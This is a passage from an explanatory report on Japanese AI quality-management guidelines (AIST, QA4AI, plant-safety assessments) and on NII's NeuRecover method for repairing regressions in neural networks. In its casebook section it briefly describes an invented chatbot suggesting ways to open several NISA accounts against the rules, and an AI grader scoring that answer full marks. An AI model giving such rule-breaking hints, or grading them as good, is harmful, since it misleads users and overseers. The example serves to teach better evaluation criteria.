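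It then needs enough images. If snow at night makes up 0.1% of the car camera's footage, a uniform sample of 10,000 frames will contain only about 10 frames of it.

Even ten correct answers would be weak evidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten tests, this chance falls to 5% only when *p* is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the detector might still fail on a quarter of snowy-night frames. With 300 passes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate drops to about 1%. The team would need about 300,000 random frames to find 300 snowy-night ones, so it is better to film in the snow. The frames should also come from many nights and junctions, because 300 consecutive frames of one traffic light are close to a single test.

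The extra frames make the data less uniform, since snowy nights are about 30 times as common in the data as on the road. AIST accepts this where safety matters most. It advises against over-representing snow in the data for a Tokyo shop that gets one or two snowy days a year, because a model trained heavily on snow may forecast ordinary days less well and reduce average profit. AIST also notes that training and test data may need different balances. The traffic-light team could keep one random test set to estimate average performance and another test set for rare dangers.

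The team still has to decide which rare cases matter. AIST distinguishes snow in summer, which a team can ignore, from snow in spring, which is rare in Tokyo but does happen. A year of data might contain neither, so the team has to consider the problem itself as well as the data.

### How it compares with QA4AI

The second edition lists QA4AI's guideline among its related documents, and the two cover much of the same ground. QA4AI's five axes correspond roughly to these parts of AIST's guideline:

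| QA4AI axis | Closest part of the AIST guideline |
|---|---|
| Data Integrity | Coverage, uniformity and adequacy of data (B-1 to B-3) |
| Model Robustness | Correctness and stability of the model (C-1 and C-2) |
| System Quality | Quality in use and the external qualities |
| Process Agility | Maintaining quality in operation (E-1), and the model of the development process |
| Customer Expectation | No matching quality, but advice on dividing work between client and developer |

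The main difference is that QA4AI offers checklists and practical advice, whereas AIST starts from the possible harm and sets requirements for each internal quality according to the level. The levels are useful in contracts because a client can specify one and the developer can use it to estimate the work and the price. AIST also hoped that outside assessors would use the guideline, much as Nakajima had proposed in 2019.

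QA4AI has no common scale that links the severity of a failure to the amount of work required. The second edition of AIST's guideline has no chapters on particular industries, so users have to adapt the general text. It also covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for training, whereas QA4AI had included content-generating systems since 2019. The makers of the factory camera could sensibly use AIST's guideline to decide how much evidence they need and QA4AI's to learn from other factories, but neither specifies what percentage of defective brackets the camera must catch.

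### Generative AI: building quality around the model

The first four editions assumed that developers know what a model is for and can choose its training data, but neither assumption holds for large language models. In an annex to the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントにおけるAIの新潮流への対応* (2023), the committee identified two main problems. Responsibility is now split between the company that trains a general-purpose model and those that build products on it, and a model may reproduce parts of its training data almost word for word.

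The committee responded with a separate document, AIST's *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン*, published on 26 May 2025. It is mainly for companies that build systems on another firm's model. It covers quality management for the system and treats the model as a component from an outside supplier. The system's specific purpose sets the quality goal, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to say how good it must be.

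Suppose a town wants a chatbot to tell residents when to put out their rubbish. The goal is the right day for the right street. The town can't retrain the model, but it can control nearly everything around it:

1. An input filter turns away questions about other subjects.
2. A search component finds the street in the current collection calendar and adds the entry to the prompt.
3. The town's standing instructions tell the model to answer only from that entry.
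4. An output filter blocks any date that isn't in the calendar.
5. If no answer passes, the chatbot gives the resident the office's telephone number.

The chatbot can be reliable even if the model has no information about the town's rubbish. In a footnote, AIST compares the model to a wild horse and the developer's job to a rodeo.

This approach also let AIST return to the SQuaRE standards, which had fitted trained models badly. Most of the parts around a language model are conventional software, so AIST could base its list of qualities on SQuaRE and add fairness and privacy. Prompts are the exception. AIST has developers experiment with them early to find out whether the model can do the job at all, then manage the finished prompt as a separate component.

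Filters work less well when the answer is open-ended. The developer then depends more on the model itself, and AIST mainly advises choosing one whose maker discloses enough about its quality. AIST acknowledges that customers can seldom demand more disclosure, so this advice helps only if a model whose maker already discloses enough is also good enough for the job.

### Matching images to words

The multimodal guideline followed ten months later, on 30 March 2026. It deals mainly with systems that take text and still images and produce text. Their particular difficulty is that people looking at the same picture disagree about what matters in it, so a team can't easily say what a correct description is. AIST therefore defines four levels of matching images to words:

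1. **Objects.** The system recognises what is in the picture, such as a dog or a car.
2. **Attributes.** It links each property to the right object. Given a red car and a white house, it doesn't describe a red house.
3. **Relations.** It gets positions and other relations right, such as a desk to the right of a man.
4. **Abstract judgement.** It interprets the scene as a whole, and doesn't mistake a festival for a riot.

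These levels, unlike those for risk avoidance, describe abilities, and a team picks the ones its product needs. AIST recommends using the fourth level only where unavoidable, and breaking abstract judgements into things people can check. The levels apply only to what both a picture and a sentence can express. A photograph can show that a bag is brown but not where its leather came from, so the team has to check a claim about the leather's origin in some other way.

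One of the guideline's three case studies is a tool that helps people inspect bridges and tunnels. For a new inspector, it should point out visible damage and name it correctly, which mostly needs the first two levels. For a chief engineer, it should connect several faint signs, compare them with earlier inspections and suggest which repairs are urgent, which needs the second and third levels and some of the fourth. In both cases the tool should separate evidence from opinion, and a person makes the final decision. AIST suggests running a trial period to see what the tool misses, and measuring whether it saves time and makes inspectors agree more often. All three cases are invented, so they show how to apply the method but not whether it works.

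The guideline excludes agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own and change things in the outside world. It also doesn't cover attacks on multimodal systems, although AI security is one of its five external qualities. The committee expressed regret for this second omission in a footnote and left the subject for the next edition.

### Falling behind the technology

AIST's own researchers think guidelines can no longer keep up with the technology. In July 2025, two months after the generative AI guideline came out, Oiwa and Konishi (2025) said in *先端AIの品質マネジメントについての今後の展望* that the committee had to keep rewriting the guideline as the technology changed. They thought the result was useful but far too late. Work on conventional software reliability had developed alongside the technology for decades, but with machine learning they had six or seven years and were only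 just in time. They said this approach would certainly be too slow for future AI.

According to Oiwa's *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026), deep learning took off in 2012, its risks became clear in about 2019, and an international technical report on AI and functional safety followed in 2024. Language models took off in 2022, and their risks were clear within a year or two. AIST took from 2023 to 2025 to write its guideline, and Oiwa could not give a date for a standard.

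Oiwa and Konishi proposed starting work on guidelines before the technology arrives. Researchers would forecast which risks might appear in the next five to seven years, schedule guidelines in advance, and have provisional measures ready when they are needed. The two accepted that such drafts would be imperfect and need revision. By May 2026, AIST had produced a forecast of AI risks five to ten years ahead, with 15 research topics, including preparing for whatever replaces the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

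Agents are an early test of this plan, and AIST did not have a guideline ready before companies began building them. It held a two-day camp in August 2025 to outline one, but Oiwa's May 2026 overview still described agents as current work and listed no finished guideline. Japan's separate AI Safety Institute revised its own guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), in July 2026 because agents were spreading. It had also added multimodal models in March 2025, a year before AIST's guideline on them. The institute's task is easier because its guide sets out what to evaluate, while AIST's guidelines explain how to achieve it, but companies already building agents needed both kinds of guidance.

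## Use by companies and regulators, and NII's work on repairing models

The first edition of AIST's guidelines had an official user within nine months, although the guidelines have lagged behind the technology. Japan's refineries and chemical plants had ageing equipment and too few safety staff. Machine learning could help with both problems, but plant owners had no accepted way to decide how far to trust it. One owner told interviewers that the company would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, but added that such equipment may not need inspecting.

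Japan's industry ministry, labour ministry and fire agency issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) through their Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. Plant operators and experts in safety and AI worked on the guidelines from April 2020 to March 2021.

### How the plant guidance adapts the two guidelines

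The council kept AIST's three levels of quality and adopted its requirements for internal quality unchanged. It dropped fairness because the models assess equipment, not people. The council took less from QA4AI, adding points from its chapter on industrial processes to the checklists as practical advice on meeting AIST's requirements.

The council also reworked AIST's table for setting the level of risk avoidance. A plant owner looks up how much harm a mistake by the model could do, and how far people can catch the mistake first:

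| Worst likely result of a mistake | Plant acts on the model's result directly | A person confirms the result | Model only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury that needs treatment, or 10 million yen or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
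| The same, but people could easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher number means more work on data and testing. A full assessment follows the international standards for safety equipment, which have four safety integrity levels. The council allows a machine learning component to be assigned only the lowest. For equipment that has to act only occasionally, the allowed failure rate at that level is between one time in ten and one time in a hundred. If the assessment requires a stricter level, the owner has to redesign the system so that something other than the model keeps the plant safe.

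### Inspecting pipes from photographs

One of the council's five cases is a model that checks photographs of pipes for corrosion. Maintenance engineers look only at the photographs it flags, instead of regularly inspecting the pipes by eye.

The owner first states the quality in use: the system must not overlook a pipe that needs inspecting and should reduce the number of inspections. For the external qualities, this means the model should miss as few corroded pipes as possible and keep false alarms within a set range.

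The level of risk avoidance depends on whether anyone checks the photographs that the model clears. An engineer checks every alarm, but nobody looks at the cleared photographs, so the left-hand column of the table applies. If a leak could injure someone badly enough to need treatment, the owner has to carry out a full assessment. If an engineer instead looks at every photograph and the model only marks suspicious spots, the right-hand column applies and the level is 0.2, but the plant saves much less labour.

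In its advice on data for pipes, the council notes that if a pipe is wrapped in insulation, the model will assess the condition of the insulation rather than the metal. Paint can hide the pipe's colour, snow can hide the pipe, and drone photographs may be blurred. The council advises the team to include data that covers differences in sunlight, weather, season and time of day.

Once the system is running, the council recommends comparing the model's judgements with the results of the visual inspections that follow. But engineers inspect only the pipes that the model flags, so the comparison will reveal false alarms but not missed corrosion. To find missed corrosion, an owner also has to inspect a sample of the pipes that the model cleared.

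Several companies have used AIST's method. The council supplies a template for recording an assessment and has published completed examples. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC completed one for a model that grades corrosion in pipe images as A, B or C, with a target that limits how often it grades a C as an A or B. Other examples come from ENEOS with Preferred Networks, and from Yokogawa Electric with the chemical company JSR. These records are good evidence that engineers can apply the method to real equipment, but they don't show how many other plants have done so or whether accidents became rarer.

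### Official references

Other official documents show that the AIST guideline is well known, but contain less information about its use. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published version 1.02 of its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* in May 2026, and the guidebook's only appendix is about the fourth edition of AIST's guideline. The guidebook is not legally binding, and the appendix takes up about three of its nearly 90 pages.

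AIST also says it contributed to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 international technical report on AI and functional safety. The claim appears in a list of achievements on the website of the AI Quality Management Initiative, an industry consortium that AIST set up. The list has no details about which parts of the report came from AIST.

### Help for companies

AIST recognised that its guideline left out details engineers need. Its committee tried to supply them in AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022), which has more than 220 pages of worked examples and assessment sheets. The guide is written from the viewpoint of a contractor developing five products: object detection for self-driving cars, inspection of metal castings, recognition of postal codes, prediction of house prices, and automated guided vehicles. The first four examples go through the internal qualities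 one by one, while the last stops at the business requirements. All five systems are fictional and were created to demonstrate the method, so they are not evidence of adoption.

AIST also runs a course on AI quality management and was advertising its seventh round in May 2026. The consortium began work in April 2025. It offers members news about regulation and a joint voice in international standards, and promises they will no longer have to worry about how far to go in evaluating quality. Seo had wanted the guideline to give companies the same reassurance.

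### What companies report doing

A company can cite a guideline without applying much of it. The link in SmartHR's slides, for example, does not show which of QA4AI's checks the staff carried out.

Mitsubishi Electric describes its own practice much more fully in *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集*, an April 2026 casebook from the AI Quality Management Initiative. The company decided that its long-established quality system needed five changes for AI, including roughly weekly risk reviews and safety checks inside its development tools. It defined more than 90 practices so that each department knows its part. It also condensed the risks listed in various guidelines into a single chart, where teams share concerns by adding notes, much like sticky notes. The company wanted people to talk about risk routinely without a heavy procedure.

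The account names neither QA4AI's guideline nor AIST's, and gives no figures on whether products improved. Mitsubishi Electric employs Toku, who helps run QA4AI and has sat on AIST's committee, so the company is not an outside user.

An unnamed company in the casebook, "Company B", provides better evidence of influence. It grades economic harm in five steps: no expected loss, slightly reduced profit, specific losses that the firm cannot ignore, serious damage to its operations, and a threat to its survival. The wording almost exactly matches AIST's first edition, as the Liaison Council reproduced it, although the casebook does not credit AIST. Company B very probably took the scale from the guideline and built it into its own procedure. It has also added a scale for human rights violations, which covers fairness and privacy.

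The casebook also addresses the lack of pass marks for chatbots. Sugiyama wrote an example about NISA, Japan's tax-free investment accounts, which are limited to one per person. A user asks how a manga character might open several, and the chatbot suggests some ways. Sugiyama had a language model grade this answer using a standard test of relevance, and it gave full marks because the answer addressed the question. When Sugiyama added the NISA rules to the grading instructions and stated that hints on breaking them were unacceptable even in fiction, the grade fell to zero.

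Sugiyama then added the same rules to the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot declined the request and explained why. The conversation is invented, though Sugiyama based it on real model output. The example shows how a company can turn a general heading such as safety into a test for its own product, a step that QA4AI's list leaves to its users.

### When an update makes some answers worse

Both guidelines call for teams to recheck a model after each update, but they cannot prevent regressions, which are cases the system handled correctly before the update and gets wrong after it.

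Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test images, or 95.0%. After retraining with extra data, it corrects 160 of the 500 errors but gets 100 other images wrong, so it is right on 9,560, or 95.6%. If 12 of the 100 new errors are missed pedestrians at dusk whom the old model detected, the car has become more dangerous at dusk even though the detector's overall accuracy has risen.

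The new errors also create work. If engineers have already examined all 500 old failures and explained to a safety reviewer why each was tolerable, they must now do the same for the 100 new ones. They will have to repeat this for any new errors after every retraining.

The national project that Ishikawa led, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), dealt with such problems. *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*, or eAI, combined three earlier feasibility studies, including one by Yoshioka. Ishikawa took over from Yoshioka as leader for the full project, according to JST's 2020 evaluation of Ishikawa and colleagues. The full project ran from January 2021 to March 2025. NII worked on repairing models and on a safety benchmark for self-driving cars. Kyushu University and the University of Tokyo also worked on repair,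 while other universities and hospitals worked on medical AI, new kinds of model and methods for analysing requirements.

### How NeuRecover chooses what to change

The best documented repair method is NeuRecover, which Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues developed with partial funding from the project and described in *NeuRecover* (2022). Six of the seven authors worked at Fujitsu, and the other, Ishikawa, was from NII.

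Retraining can alter every weight, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. NeuRecover alters only a few, and it uses the model's own training history to find them. If the model once classified an image correctly and then lost the ability, the weights that changed in between are the likely cause. The method has four steps:

1. **Compare two versions.** The team keeps a copy of the model from one training round before the last. It runs both versions on images that it held back from training, and collects the *regressed* images (right before, wrong now) and the *improved* ones (wrong before, right now).
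2. **Measure each weight's influence.** NeuRecover calculates how much the weight changed between the two versions. For each group of images, it also calculates how strong a signal passes through the weight, and how much the model's error would change if the weight changed slightly.
3. **Select the suspects.** It picks weights that changed a lot and strongly influence the regressed images by both measures. It then removes any that also strongly influence the improved images by both measures.
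4. **Search for better values.** It tries many combinations of new values for the remaining weights. A combination scores well if it corrects wrong images and leaves right ones alone.

Suppose weights 3, 8 and 12 all changed a lot and influence the regressed images, but weight 8 also influences the improved ones. NeuRecover changes only 3 and 12, because changing 8 might undo something useful the model has just learned.

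The search in step 4 uses a technique called particle swarm optimization, in which 200 candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The score for each candidate is

(*p* + 1) / (*L*₁ + 1) + *α* × (*q* + 1) / (*L*₂ + 1)

Here *p* is the share of wrong images that the candidate corrects, and *q* is the share of right images that stay right. *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure the model's remaining error on the two groups. A team that cares more about avoiding regressions can raise *α*. To save time, NeuRecover checks only a sample of the right images, those that the model came closest to getting wrong.

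### What the experiments found

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on images of traffic signs, small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They used three network designs on each dataset, for nine combinations in total. They compared NeuRecover with ordinary retraining and with Arachne, an earlier repair method that selects weights using only the model's errors. Arachne's code was not public, so they wrote their own version based on its paper.

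Retraining was better when the goal was to correct errors of any kind. In networks trained for ten rounds, it corrected 12% to 46% of the errors, against 6% to 18% for NeuRecover, and it gave higher overall accuracy in all nine combinations. NeuRecover caused fewer regressions in six of the nine, but in seven of the nine it left the model slightly less accurate than before the repair.

The researchers then tried to correct only one common error, either cats classified as dogs or shirts classified as T-shirts. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of these errors that the method corrected. The second is the percentage of all previously correct images that the model misclassified after the repair.

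| Images and network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4 / 1.8 | 37.6 / 6.5 | 35.9 / 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6 / 0.5 | 33.2 / 3.7 | 17.3 / 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9 / 2.0 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 9.4 / 8.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 8.2 / 0.5 | 19.1 / 2.9 | 22.5 / 3.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 9.5 / 0.7 | 15.3 / 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0 / 0.2 | 70.3 / 15.7 | 9.2 / 2.3 |

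The second figure matters more than it seems to, because a model gets far more answers right than wrong. In the second row, NeuRecover corrected about 16 of 339 targeted errors but made the model misclassify about 40 images it had previously got right. Retraining corrected about 59 errors and introduced about 400. NeuRecover therefore suits a team that has to justify every new failure, but it does very little for a team that mainly needs to fix the targeted errors.

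The training history helped, as the method caused more regressions in seven of the nine combinations when the researchers let it change weights that influenced the improved images. The researchers also discussed narrow repairs with practitioners from more than ten companies, who agreed that they needed such repairs. One example was mistaking a stop sign for something else, which is much worse than most other errors.

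Fujitsu later tried the method on an industrial problem. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025), first presented in 2023, describes how the team adapted NeuRecover's scoring formula to a company's requirements and suppressed regressions. All four authors also worked on NeuRecover, so the trial was not independent.

### Weighing errors by risk

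NeuRecover's formula gives the same value to every image within a group, although some errors are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a detector misses 20 pedestrians and mistakes 100 cars for trucks, and the team counts a missed pedestrian as ten times as serious as a mistaken car. The total risk is 20 × 10 + 100 = 300. An update that corrects 20 of the mistaken cars but misses five more pedestrians reduces the number of errors from 120 to 105, yet raises the risk to 330. An update that misses five fewer pedestrians but mistakes 15 more cars for trucks increases the errors to 130 but cuts the risk to 265.

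Ishikawa's group at NII developed DistRep, a method that repairs each kind of error separately and then merges the repairs into one model. In *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための "Engineerable AI"技術*, Ishikawa (2023) reports that DistRep lowered the total risk on an obstacle detection benchmark that the researchers had defined with industry, in conditions where existing methods struggled to make targeted repairs.

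According to the final report by Ishikawa and colleagues, the project used 16 measures for self-driving cars, each for a different kind of misclassification in driving scenes, and improved more than half of them while keeping within the required limits. In medicine, the project more than halved the number of rare, atypical lesions that conventional AI missed in two major cancers. This result came mainly from other institutions' work on learning from small amounts of data, not from NII's work on repair.

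JST gave the project by Ishikawa and colleagues an A in its final evaluation. It praised the publications and the plans for start-up companies in both fields, some of which the researchers had already carried out. It said the remaining work was to get medical products approved, apply and evaluate the techniques in practice, and produce practical tools.

### Limits of the repair methods

The NeuRecover experiments used networks that are small and old by today's standards and had been trained for only five or ten rounds. The method changed only the fully connected layers at the end of these networks, not the convolutional layers that do most of the image processing.

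The published NeuRecover tests and the project's driving and medical trials also dealt with images, not language. Other researchers have begun to repair language models. A team from Iowa State and Tulane universities presented one method, IRepair, at a 2025 software engineering conference. The same session included *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues. One of Ishimoto's co-authors, Lei Ma, led the eAI project's team at the University of Tokyo.

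NeuRecover would be hard to use on most chatbots. It requires access to the model's weights and to a copy of the model saved earlier in training, and an organisation that builds on another company's model usually has neither.
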